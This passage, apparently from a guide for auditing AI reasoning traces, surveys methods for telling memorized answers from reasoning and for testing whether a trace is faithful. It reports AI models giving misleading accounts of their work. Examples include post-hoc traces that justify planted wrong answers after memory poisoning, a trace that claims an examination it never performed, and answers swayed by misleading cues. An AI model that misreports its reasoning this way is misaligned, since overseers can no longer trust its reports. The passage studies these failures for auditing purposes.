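Another possible cause is that models answer as if every problem had a solution. Thirty-two of the edited text problems have none, and o1 got only 13.75% of these right. Leaving them out would raise its score on the edited problems from 29.9% to about 34%, so they explain little of the loss.

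### The "memory anchor" study

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, used the edited text problems to ask whether models depend more on answers or on chains of reasoning. They put different amounts of help in the prompt. Five models took every version:

| Help in the prompt | Average accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 89.5% |
| A chain of reasoning that includes the answer | 77.0% |
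| The same chain with the answer masked | 57.9% |
| The chain without any sentence that reveals the answer | 46.5% |
| None | 28.6% |

The researchers also gave the models answers and reasoning that conflicted. The models averaged 56.6% when given a correct answer with the reasoning for the original, unedited problem, and 41.4% when given correct reasoning with the original problem's answer. When both came from the original problem, accuracy fell to 8.1%, far below the score with no help.

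Wu, Zhang and colleagues found evidence that models rely heavily on an answer in the prompt, which they can copy. The researchers conclude that models' memories are anchored to answers more than to reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show what models remember from training. Before treating a trace as independent work, an auditor should check whether the answer was already in the model's input, for instance in an attached document.

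With no help, OpenAI's o3 scored 25.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.0%, so these two models from the spring of 2025 did about as badly as the earlier ones in RoR-Bench.

### How 2026 models do

Similar tests on newer models have had mixed results. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

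Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the edited versions. In about nine in ten errors on the edited versions, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and Claude Opus 4.6 one of the largest.

The researchers also tested for memorization directly by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. When a model remembered a riddle better, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the edited version. This link makes recitation a more convincing explanation than the drop alone would.

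All nine models answered with extended reasoning turned off, so the results don't show how they would do after writing a full trace. The question "How is this possible?" also invites the reader to look for a trick.

Other tests show little or no loss. In *A2RBench* (2026), a set of abstract puzzles, replacing familiar symbols with others (such as 0 with *a*) lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy only from 39.3% to 34.8%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the original questions in CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, and 85.1% on new variants, according to *Section 6*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

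These tests differ too much to show a trend. Renaming a symbol doesn't change the method needed to solve a problem, but removing a riddle's trick does, so a model could do well on *A2RBench* and still apply templates where they don't fit.

### Other explanations for a drop

Before concluding that a model recited a solution, the auditor should rule out simpler explanations:

| Possible explanation | Control |
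|---|---|
| The edited problem is harder | Give both versions to people, and give the model unfamiliar problems that need the same method as the edit |
| The edit looks like a typing error | Tell the model to read literally, and have it restate the question |
| The edited problem is ambiguous | Have several people solve it independently, and accept every defensible answer |
| The model didn't understand a new rule | Ask an easy question about the rule |
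| The response was cut off | Allow a longer response |
| The model worked correctly but misstated the result | Compare the last step with the final answer |

**Difficulty.** In the riddle study, 100 people solved 50.5% of the original riddles and 80.5% of the edited versions. Since people found the edited versions easier, greater difficulty probably doesn't explain why the models did worse on them. Even changing a number can affect difficulty. Multiplying by 50 cents, for example, is easier than multiplying by 37. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that changing numbers also alters the mathematical constraints of a problem.

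The edited car problem is ambiguous in English translation, where the cars travel "in the opposite directions". This also describes cars driving towards each other, so a model that calculates a meeting time may have read the sentence correctly. The Chinese wording clearly means "away from each other". An edit that is sound in one language should therefore be checked again after translation.

*ReverseMath* (2026) describes an automatic way to reduce ambiguity. A model hides one number in a problem, supplies the original answer and asks for the hidden number. The café problem might become "Four baker's dozens of rolls cost €19.24. What does each roll cost?" A second model checks that the new problem has only one solution, that this solution is the hidden number and that the problem doesn't reveal it. This version of the café problem needs division, so the auditor still has to consider difficulty.

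*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) uses the Novel Operator Test to separate the effects of unfamiliar names from those of unfamiliar logic. A logical operator combines two true-or-false values into one. For example, XOR gives "true" when exactly one of the two is true. In the test, the model receives a table defining the operator and must work out the result of a chain of up to ten operations.

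Four operators keep their usual names. Four less familiar ones have invented names, such as BLIF and TARN. The last, ZENT, is XOR under a new name, so a model that knows XOR only by its name should do worse on ZENT than on XOR.

In chains of five operations, none of the five models did significantly worse on ZENT than on XOR. In chains of eight or nine, Llama 3.1 70B averaged about 94% on the familiar operators and 66% on the unfamiliar ones, but got at least 92% on ZENT. The ZENT results therefore show that the model had difficulty with the unfamiliar operators' logic rather than their names.

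In an early run with a limit of 256 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98% on XOR but 44% on ZENT. It wrote more working for ZENT, the unfamiliar name, and ran out of tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it scored 100% on ZENT.

Claude Sonnet 4 answered 31 of the 450 seven-operation problems incorrectly. In all 31, every written step was correct and the last one gave "true", but the model then answered "false". When the researchers showed it these reasoning chains in new conversations, it read the correct value from them every time.

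Eight of the errors involved the familiar operator IF-THEN, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. In a second set of 300 problems, the model made 34 errors, all of the same kind. It made none when the prompt required it to look up and record each step.

An auditor who marked only the final answers would count these as failures to follow the new rules, although the written steps followed them perfectly. The auditor could also give credit to a model that reached the right one of two possible answers through faulty steps. In a paired test, the auditor should therefore mark the steps and the answer separately.

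### When the score doesn't drop

An unchanged score also doesn't rule out memorization. The model may know a template that fits both versions, which is likely if only the price of a roll was changed. The edited version may also be easier, which would hide the effect of memorization. The CharXiv variants may have been slightly easier, since all the models in the comparison scored higher on them. If they were easier by five points, a model that had gained three points on the originals from memorization would still score two points higher on the variants.

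Images from the MMMU-Pro test were often in the training data. According to *Section 6*, Anthropic left out the test's results because equally difficult variants were hard to make.

Averages can also hide changes. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 original problems and 70 of the edited ones. It may have failed the edited versions of 20 problems it had solved, and solved the edited versions of 20 it had failed. The average is the same, but the memorization score is 0.20 because it compares each problem with its own edited version. Some of those 20 failures could still be due to chance, so the auditor should also repeat the original problems to see how often the answers change without any edit.

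For programming tasks, Anthropic used a method that needs no variants. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, another page of the same outside summary, a model compared each solution with the reference solution and gave it a memorization score between 0 and 1. Pass rates stayed stable no matter how strictly Anthropic excluded suspicious solutions. Copied solutions are therefore less likely to explain the results, but the tested model could have memorized the idea behind a solution and written it in different code.

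Finally, the edits can enter the training text too. RoR-Bench's edited problems have been public since April 2025, so a newer model might answer that the cars never meet because it has seen that answer. An auditor should write new edits for each audit and keep them private until it is over.

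## Looking for a step's origin in the training data and inside the model

Editing a problem shows only how the model's answers change. An auditor with access to the text the model learned from, or to the numbers it computes as it writes, can look for a step's origin there directly. Those numbers depend on the model's weights, the billions of values that training adjusts.

| Method | What it looks for | What it needs |
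|---|---|---|
| Exact-match search | Training passages with the same wording as the step | The training text and an index of it |
| Influence estimates | Documents that made the model more likely to write the step | The training text and the weights |
| STIM scores | Words the model prefers in the same order as their frequency in the training text | An indexed training text, and the probabilities of words the model could have written |
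| Studies of hidden states | Signs of recall or inference in the model's internal calculations | The weights |
| Circuit tracing | The parts of the model that carry information from the question to the answer | The weights |

Most auditors have neither the training text nor the weights. Companies usually keep both private for their leading models, and many models with public weights come without their training text. A company can still run these methods on its own models and report the results.

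Independent researchers mostly use fully open models, such as the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), Olmo 3 is one of the few language models released with its training text and versions saved during training, as well as its weights. For most other models, an outside auditor has to rely on problem edits or leave the origin "undecided".

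### Searching the training text

A large model's training text can run to trillions of tokens, far too many to read through for every search. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that start there. For the text "four rolls and four buns", the order is:

- and four buns
- buns
- four buns
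- four rolls and four buns
- rolls and four buns

The two places where "four" occurs are now next to each other, so a program can find them much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. The index takes about seven bytes per token, or 35 terabytes for five trillion tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and Choi, 2025) uses a compressed index that is 44% of the size of the text and can be searched on a public web page.

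Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool on infini-gram that compares a whole response with the training text:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training text.
2. It keeps the stretches made of the rarest combinations of tokens, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. It retrieves up to ten passages containing each stretch.
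4. It merges stretches that overlap and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the question and response.

For one OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens, and a typical response takes about four and a half seconds.

In one example, the model solved a competition problem and wrote that the number of ways to choose four things from ten is 210. The tool found the same line of working in the model's training text. The model may have recited the line or worked it out, since applying the formula correctly also gives 210. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of a response or as evidence for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, adds that verbatim matches can't explain how a model combined information from several sources.

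A failed search is also weak evidence, because the model may have paraphrased or translated its source. Even small changes can hide a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs with renamed variables. The new names broke long matches into short pieces that occur in many documents, so the tool ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did for passages of more than 15 tokens. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search engine that tolerates substituted, added and missing words, which should catch more of these cases.

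Exact search is most useful when the wording is long and unusual. A match for "52 × 0.37 = 19.24" would be weak evidence of copying, but a match for a whole paragraph with odd phrasing and labels would be hard to explain any other way.

### Estimating which documents shaped an answer

An influence estimate asks how the model would have behaved if it had never seen a particular document. The direct way to find out is to train the model again without that document, but nobody can afford to do this for each of several billion documents. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

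*I*(*d*, *a*) = ∇*L*(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*)

Here *d* is the document, *a* is the answer, and *L* is the loss, which is low when the model assigns a text high probability. The gradient ∇*L* lists how much the loss would change with a small increase in each weight. If the document and the answer have similar gradients, learning from the document also makes the answer more likely. The formula corrects this comparison using the matrix *H*, which describes the curvature of the loss.

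Suppose a model had only two weights, and we ignore *H*. The gradient for "Four baker's dozens is 52 rolls" is (2, 1). A page that multiplies other numbers by 13 has the gradient (3, 1), so its influence is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. A poem about bread has the gradient (1, −2), so its influence is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. The multiplication page made the sentence more likely, although the page doesn't contain the answer.

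Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* to compare how models recall facts with how they carry out procedures. Two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, each answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple maths problems with written steps. For each response, the researchers ranked five million training documents by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer.

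| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Maths problems with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of 20 arithmetic problems, the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500, so the maths answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

The influential documents for problems about the slope of a line often explained the method as a formula or computer code. At least one such document was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents that influenced one slope problem tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures they had learned, not retrieving answers.

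An applied conclusion may have a mixed origin. The model may have learned the rule from its training text but worked out the result for the numbers in the problem.

The study ranked only a sample of five million documents, because ranking the full training text for one question would take about as much computing as training the model. The models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, partly because the documents they found were so relevant. They also didn't examine the later training in which the models learned to follow instructions.

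### How reliable are influence estimates?

A training document may influence a model's answer without stating the fact that the answer gives. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared a new influence method with ordinary word search on a model with 8 billion weights. Word search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while the influence method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to answer correctly after one extra training step on them. Some of these passages only made a name or a type of answer more familiar. So a document search can find a source that supports a claim without showing why the model wrote it, and an influence estimate can find text that led the model to write the claim but doesn't support it.

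Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence estimates by retraining small models. To study a fact such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", they removed the sentences that mentioned both names, plus many that mentioned only the rarer one. If a model learned the fact from the full text but not from the reduced text, an accurate estimate should rank the relevant sentences among the most influential.

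On average, at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both names, or 26% for models trained on Wikipedia. With one method on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the names. The methods did better on some points of grammar, where up to 86% of the top ten were relevant.

Removing sentences about a fact from the training text can also have unexpected effects. Without "Warsaw" in its training text, a model could correctly name Prague as the Czech capital, because a likely wrong answer was no longer there. Removing the sentences lowered accuracy by only three or four percentage points on facts that the text covered well. A model may therefore recall some facts that have no single source in its training text.

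Influence estimates are probably more reliable for types of documents than for individual documents. In the study that Ai2 describes, two outside researchers estimated how much 5.68 million documents influenced Olmo 3's answers. Its answers to questions about social situations depended unusually heavily on stories and conversations. When the researchers made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, its score on these questions fell more than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This shows that the documents mattered for the skill, but it doesn't identify the source of any single reasoning step.

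### STIM

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, introduced a method that examines each token of a trace separately. It is called STIM, short for Source-aware Token-level Identification of Memorization. It measures whether the model prefers tokens in the same order as their frequency in the training text. For each token, the method works as follows:

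1. Take the 20 tokens the model considered most likely at that point, with their probabilities.
2. For the **local** score, find the longest run of words just before the token that also precedes it somewhere in the training text. Count how often each of the 20 candidates follows that run.
3. For the **long-range** score, find the five tokens in the question that most affected the model's choice. Count how often each candidate occurs together with them.
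4. For the **mid-range** score, find the shortest stretch of the model's own response that is enough to make it produce the token. Take the five most important tokens in that stretch and again count how often each candidate occurs with them.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the probabilities and each set of counts. The highest of the three results is the token's overall score, and shows which source was dominant.

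A rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of candidates and *d* is the difference between a candidate's two ranks.

Suppose the bakery trace wrongly says, "Four baker's dozens make 48." The longest matching run is "dozens make", and there are only five candidates. With invented figures, the local score would be:

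| Candidate | Probability | Rank | Times it follows "dozens make" | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.50 | 1 | 900 | 1 | 0 |
| 52 | 0.30 | 2 | 20 | 5 | 9 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 3 | 300 | 2 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 4 | 100 | 3 | 1 |
| 60 | 0.04 | 5 | 50 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 12) / (5 × 24) = 0.4. If the mid-range score were 0.1 and the long-range score 0.3, the local pattern would be dominant. The model could then have written 48 because that number often follows "dozens make", without accounting for the word "baker's".

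Li and colleagues applied STIM to OLMo 2 13B on four tasks: school maths problems, bare calculations, counting fruit in a list and capitalising book titles. They also made unfamiliar versions, for example by writing numbers in base 2 or naming rarer fruit. For each task and version, they sampled 200 responses with wrong answers and 200 with right ones. A process reward model identified the first faulty step in each wrong response, and GPT-4o marked the wrong tokens in it.

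The local score was the highest of the three for 67% of the wrong tokens in the familiar maths problems, the largest share. The other shares ranged from 44% to 66%, with 47% in the unfamiliar maths problems.

These shares don't measure how many errors local patterns caused. One of the three scores has to be highest even if all three are low. Local scores may also be highest for most correct tokens, since the words just before a token usually help a lot in predicting it. A fair test would compare the shares for wrong and correct tokens.

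STIM can still help an auditor find an error within a faulty step. The token with the highest overall score was wrong 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a token chosen at random. In the maths problems, the figures were 45.5% and 15.8%. But the highest-scoring token was usually correct, even though the researchers had chosen steps they already believed to be faulty.

A high score alone does not indicate an error. Correct steps had higher scores than wrong ones on familiar problems, probably because the patterns the model had learned fitted the problem, but wrong steps had higher scores on unfamiliar problems. An auditor would therefore need to know how familiar a problem was before interpreting a score. The score is best used to look for errors in a step that has already failed another check.

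### Why frequency doesn't prove copying

A model can give the highest probability to a common continuation without having copied it. In any large body of text, the most common number after "7 × 3 =" is surely 21, because most people get the answer right. A model that calculates the product will also give 21 the highest probability.

Grammar has a similar effect. After "four baker's", "dozens" is more common than "dozen's" in the training text, and a competent writer who had never seen that text could rank the candidates in much the same way.

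The counts may also be slightly off. Li and colleagues counted tokens in the Dolma 1.7 collection, which they describe as OLMo 2's training text, but the OLMoTrace paper lists a different collection for the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2. If the smaller model was trained on that collection too, the STIM counts only approximate those in its actual training text.

Showing that a pattern caused a token would require an intervention, such as training a model without the passages that contain the pattern and checking whether it still writes the token.

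### A direction that separates recall from reasoning

Looking inside the model doesn't require its training text. As a model processes each token, every layer of its calculations produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can read these numbers, or change them and see what happens to the answer.

In March 2025, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported a simple pattern in hidden states. They gave models one set of questions that mainly need recall and another that mainly need reasoning. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states at the end of the questions in each set, then subtracted one average from the other:

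*r* = average *h* for reasoning questions − average *h* for recall questions

If hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the direction *r* would be (4, 0). A question's position along this direction separated the two sets well in all the models studied. It also rose with GPT-4o's estimate of how much reasoning the question needed, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for one model and 0.75 for another.

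The researchers then changed the hidden states while the model was answering:

*h*′ = *h* + α*r*

A positive α moves the hidden state towards reasoning, and a negative α moves it towards recall. With α = 0.1, the state (2, 3) in the example would become (2.4, 3). They used positive values for reasoning questions and negative values for recall questions, and chose the amounts using separate practice questions. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the change:

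| Model | General questions needing recall | General questions needing reasoning | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 41.1% → 48.3% | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% |
| Gemma2-9B | 37.5% → 50.1% | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% → 43.6% | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 19.4% → 25.0% | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% |

Accuracy rose in every case shown, by 0.8 to 15.5 percentage points. The direction therefore seems to reflect the type of question and also affect how the model answers.

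Hong and colleagues also tested the change on 184 questions that the model had answered incorrectly and whose hidden states were on the "wrong" side. After the change, the model got 21% of them right. This is less impressive than it looks, because accuracy started at zero and could only go up. Moving the hidden states equally far in a random direction would show how much of the gain came from this particular direction.

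The method is hard to apply to a single step of a trace because it uses the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. The labels also describe what a question normally requires, but a model could have memorized the solution to a question that normally needs reasoning.

Hong and colleagues found a hint of this with school maths problems. Moving the hidden states away from reasoning lowered accuracy more on new versions of the problems than on the published ones. A very small move (α = −0.05) slightly improved accuracy on the published problems. They suspect that the models had seen those problems in training. However, this evidence applies to the whole set and doesn't identify which solutions a model recited.

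### Retrieval and analysis within a trace

In *PRISM*, Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026) split traces into steps at blank lines and had another model sort the steps into four types: setup and retrieval, analysis and computation, uncertainty and verification, and final answer. They then recorded the hidden states at the first token of each step.

The paper plots the hidden states, reduced to two dimensions, for the one model and test it presents in detail. The uncertainty and verification steps were in a separate region, but the other three types were close together. So the plot separates doubt from the rest of the trace more clearly than it separates retrieval from analysis. Retrieval and analysis might still be separate in the dimensions the plot leaves out.

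The hidden states contained some information about the next step. Chang and colleagues grouped them into six patterns. When a retrieval step ended in one of these patterns, the next step was also retrieval 80% of the time, compared with 35% for another pattern. These are associations, since the researchers observed the hidden states in this analysis without changing them.

The categories also differ from the ones an auditor needs. "Setup and retrieval" includes restating the problem, which requires no stored knowledge. An "analysis" step may contain both a recited fact and a calculation, and the hidden state at its first token may reflect only one of them.

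### Tracing two-step questions

Some questions have an intermediate answer that the question doesn't mention. An example is "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" If Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen, the answer is Helen. A model that infers the answer should represent Drew along the way, but a model that memorized the question and answer together wouldn't need to.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small models from scratch on invented facts like these. They then traced the circuit, meaning the parts of a model and the connections between them that produce the answer. Attention heads, which move information from one word to another, turned out to work in a clear order on questions the model had never seen:

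1. In the first layer, one head picks up "Adam".
2. In the second layer, two heads pick up "mentor", which lets the model identify Drew.
3. In the third layer, one head picks up "crush", which lets the model get from Drew to Helen.

To test this account, the researchers disabled the heads by blocking the information they receive from other words. They disabled the two "mentor" heads together because either could replace the other. Disabling the head or heads at any of the three stages made the model much less able to produce the right answer. The researchers also removed information about Drew from the hidden states until a simple program could identify the intermediate person less than 10% of the time, which also made correct answers much less likely.

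These experiments are good evidence that the model inferred the answers in two steps. They were possible because the researchers had written all the training text and knew which questions were new. An auditor could look for the intermediate answer in the same way when a commercial model is asked about real people, but couldn't be sure the model had never read the final answer.

### When recall and inference share machinery

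Du and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to find out what happens when a model memorizes a wrong answer, so they gave false answers to 5% of the training questions. They did the same with the training examples for a second model, which learned to add four-digit numbers. One example was 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The correct sum is 5485, so the model could produce 7143 only by memorizing it.

By the end of training, both models gave the false answers almost perfectly, and they also answered almost all new questions correctly. The researchers then examined what the addition model was doing when it gave a false answer. They used a technique that reads off the answer a model would give if its calculations stopped at an earlier layer, and looked at the first digit:

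| Sums with a memorized false answer | After the third layer | After the fourth and last layer |
|---|---|---|
| First digit of the correct sum | About 50% | About 0% |
| First digit of the memorized answer | About 10% | About 100% |

The model was often still working out the correct sum and replacing it with the memorized one at the end.

The two-step questions gave a similar result. The circuit for memorized false answers contained almost all of the circuit for correct answers to new questions. About 18% of the model's connections belonged to both circuits, 19% only to the memorization circuit and 1% only to the circuit for new questions. Removing the intermediate person from the hidden states also made the model less likely to give a memorized answer, although it could in principle have produced that answer directly from the question. The effect was smaller than for new questions, so the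 model seems to have stored each memorized answer across several clues.

Memorization changed the existing calculations only slightly. For the sum 3536 + 4028, the model memorized the false answer 6108 instead of the correct 7564. One unit's activation for this sum fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards, but its response to most other sums changed little. Restoring the activations from before memorization made the false answers much weaker and left new sums almost unaffected.

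These were small models with four or eight layers, and they answered without writing a trace. Recall and inference may be further apart in a large model. The experiment also depended on the memorized answers being false. If a model has memorized a correct answer, recall and inference give the same result, so finding that answer in an early layer can't show which process produced it.

Still, the results are a problem for any label that forces a choice between "recalled" and "worked out". The model recalled 7143, but it used much of the machinery of addition to do so. A more useful record has separate entries for evidence of recall and evidence of inference, because a step can have both. If an auditor had access to the relevant training text, the record for the bakery trace's 52 rolls might read:

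- **Evidence of recall:** "Four baker's dozens is 52" occurs in the training text.
- **Evidence of inference:** The model gives the right number for five, six and seven baker's dozens, and a search found none of those sentences in the training text.
- **Origin:** Undecided for this sentence, though the model can do the calculation.

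## Testing whether the written steps produced the answer

Every step is correct in the trace that puts the café's bill at €19.24. But the model may have reached that total another way before writing any of the steps, and then written a calculation that leads to it. The trace would then be a post-hoc explanation, meaning one that justifies an answer the model already had.

A trace is faithful if the steps in it are the ones that produced the answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), this requires that the steps have a causal effect, that the answer depends on them, and that the trace omits no critical cause. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, as *SIFT* (2026) points out, so researchers approximate it, often by intervening on the model and checking whether the answer changes.

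*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) notes that a trace can be unfaithful without being post-hoc. For example, a model might actually work through its written steps but leave out a hint from the user that changed its answer.

### Which conclusions are at risk

Unfaithful steps, meaning ones that did not produce the answer, have little effect on judgments of whether a claim is supported, because a calculation or a trial is equally strong evidence however the model reached the claim.

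Conclusions about how the model reached its answer are much more open to doubt. A sound trace alone doesn't show that the model used the steps in it, or that the trace mentions everything that influenced the answer. Correcting a faulty step may also leave the answer unchanged.

Support for a step is weaker when it consists only of the model's word. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition problem that asks for which positive integers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. Its answer, *n* = 1, was correct, but the trace contained no such examination. An auditor who asks for the missing derivation can reject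 this step without testing faithfulness, but one who accepts the reported examination as evidence is trusting the trace to be an accurate record.

Ordinary reading can also reveal a right answer with a wrong argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) looks at 24 traces that had a correct answer and at least one reasoning error. In 22, the error was in a side remark, an attempt the model abandoned or repaired, or a figure that didn't affect the conclusion. The other two had no valid argument for the answer. In one, the model had to say whether a mute raises or lowers a resonance frequency of a violin. It answered "lowers" because the amplitude falls, but amplitude is a different quantity from frequency. The frequency actually falls because the mute adds mass.

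### Misleading cues and planted answers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, tested how far answers depend on the trace and how far on memory. They used 11 open-weight models with roughly 1 to 32 billion weights, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and kept only questions that the model had answered correctly. They interfered in three ways:

1. **A cue in the trace.** They added a sentence to the model's own trace, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is B", where B was wrong. The model then continued to an answer.
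2. **A planted memory.** They trained the model to give a particular wrong answer to the question, with no reasoning attached, then let it write a new trace. This is called memory poisoning.
3. **Both together.** The cue and the planted memory pointed either to the same wrong answer or to different ones.

The planting worked well. When models had to answer immediately, they gave the planted answer to between 88% and 98% of the questions, depending on the subject, and their accuracy in other subjects hardly changed.

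The researchers then measured how often a model that wrote a trace ended up with the wrong answer they had aimed for. The table gives the results for a follow-up test on 400 open questions with short answers, which they say closely match those for multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Memory alone | Cue alone | Both, same answer | In conflict: cue won | In conflict: memory won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
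| R1-Llama-8B | 32.0% | 56.3% | 65.2% | 45.8% | 18.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 29.2% | 64.2% | 77.2% | 12.1% | 55.2% |
| Phi4-mini | 9.5% | 35.2% | 43.1% | 34.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 17.9% | 34.0% | 27.7% | 9.3% |

Both a cue in the text of the trace and a planted memory could change the answer in every model, most effectively when they agreed. When they conflicted, three of the four models followed the cue more often than the memory. R1-Qwen-7B's result is puzzling, because it gave the planted answer more often when a cue pointed to a different answer than when there was no cue. On multiple-choice maths and logic questions, the same model followed the cue 76.2% of the time and its planted memory only 5.9%.

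Across the main experiments, both kinds of interference worked least often in maths and logic. They also worked less often on larger models than on smaller ones, and less often on models trained by reinforcement learning than on distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's output.

Wang, Li and colleagues read these low rates as a sign that reasoning dominates. But a model that already has the right answer firmly stored could also resist both a bad cue and a planted memory without using its trace. The cue is also testimony rather than a step in an argument, so a model following it shows that words in the trace can affect the answer, but not that the original steps did.

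### A measure of post-hoc explanation

After planting a wrong answer, the researchers also checked whether the new trace supported it. Their post-hoc explanation rate is the share of all questions on which the model gives the planted answer and the trace also reaches it.

In one case, R1-Qwen-7B originally placed the Krebs cycle, a stage in how cells release energy, in the mitochondrial matrix, which is correct. After the researchers planted "intermembrane space", the model wrote that most of the cycle's steps happen there. A reader could not tell from this trace that training had supplied the conclusion, but could still find the false fact by checking a reference book.

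Distilled models had much higher post-hoc explanation rates than the others, and larger models had lower ones. However, a model that rarely gives the planted answer has few chances to justify it. Suppose one model gives planted answers to 30% of questions and argues for them in 24%, while another gives them to 10% and argues for them in 8%. The first model's post-hoc explanation rate is three times the second's, but each model justifies 80% of the planted answers it gives. Dividing each model's post-hoc explanation rate by the rate at which it gives planted answers would make the comparison fairer.

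The distilled models also differ from the rest in more than their training method. A cleaner comparison takes two distilled models and trains them further on maths and logic. The table shows how often the cue and the planted memory won when they conflicted:

| Further training | R1-Llama-8B: cue | R1-Llama-8B: memory | R1-Qwen-7B: cue | R1-Qwen-7B: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 38.1% | 76.2% | 5.9% |
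| Imitating correct answers | 39.2% | 31.1% | 73.5% | 7.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.9% | 26.2% | 35.6% | 23.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with forgetting | 19.7% | 23.4% | 29.5% | 20.1% |

Reinforcement learning made both models harder to mislead overall, but R1-Qwen-7B gave planted answers about four times as often as before. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't reliably reduce memory's influence on a model's answers.

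The last row shows FARL, the researchers' own method. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer even if the model recalled it and made up the steps. FARL therefore alternates this training with rounds in which the model unlearns stored answers. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, FARL raised R1-Llama-8B's accuracy on maths and logic from 86.9% to 89.1% but lowered R1-Qwen-7B's from 93.2% to 92.4%.

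The researchers also identified the attention heads in R1-Llama-8B whose activity best predicted which of the two answers the model would give. When they restored the top 5% of heads to their activity before the planting, the model returned to its original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. This is good evidence that those heads help decide between the two answers, at least for this model and these planted memories.

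### Answers that are readable early

Planted memories show what can happen, but not how often a model settles its answer early without interference. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied this in DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large open-weight models. At many points in each trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

- A **probe**, a small program trained on the model's hidden states, estimated the answer from those states.
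- A **forced answer** came from cutting the trace off and making the model choose at once.
- An **outside reader**, another language model, saw only the text so far and named an answer if the text showed that the model had committed to one.

On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that relies mainly on recall, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the beginning, while the outside reader matched their accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started much less accurate and improved gradually.

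To measure the mismatch, Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly accuracy rose for each method as the trace went on. A value near zero means that the text revealed the answer at about the same rate as the hidden states or forced answers did:

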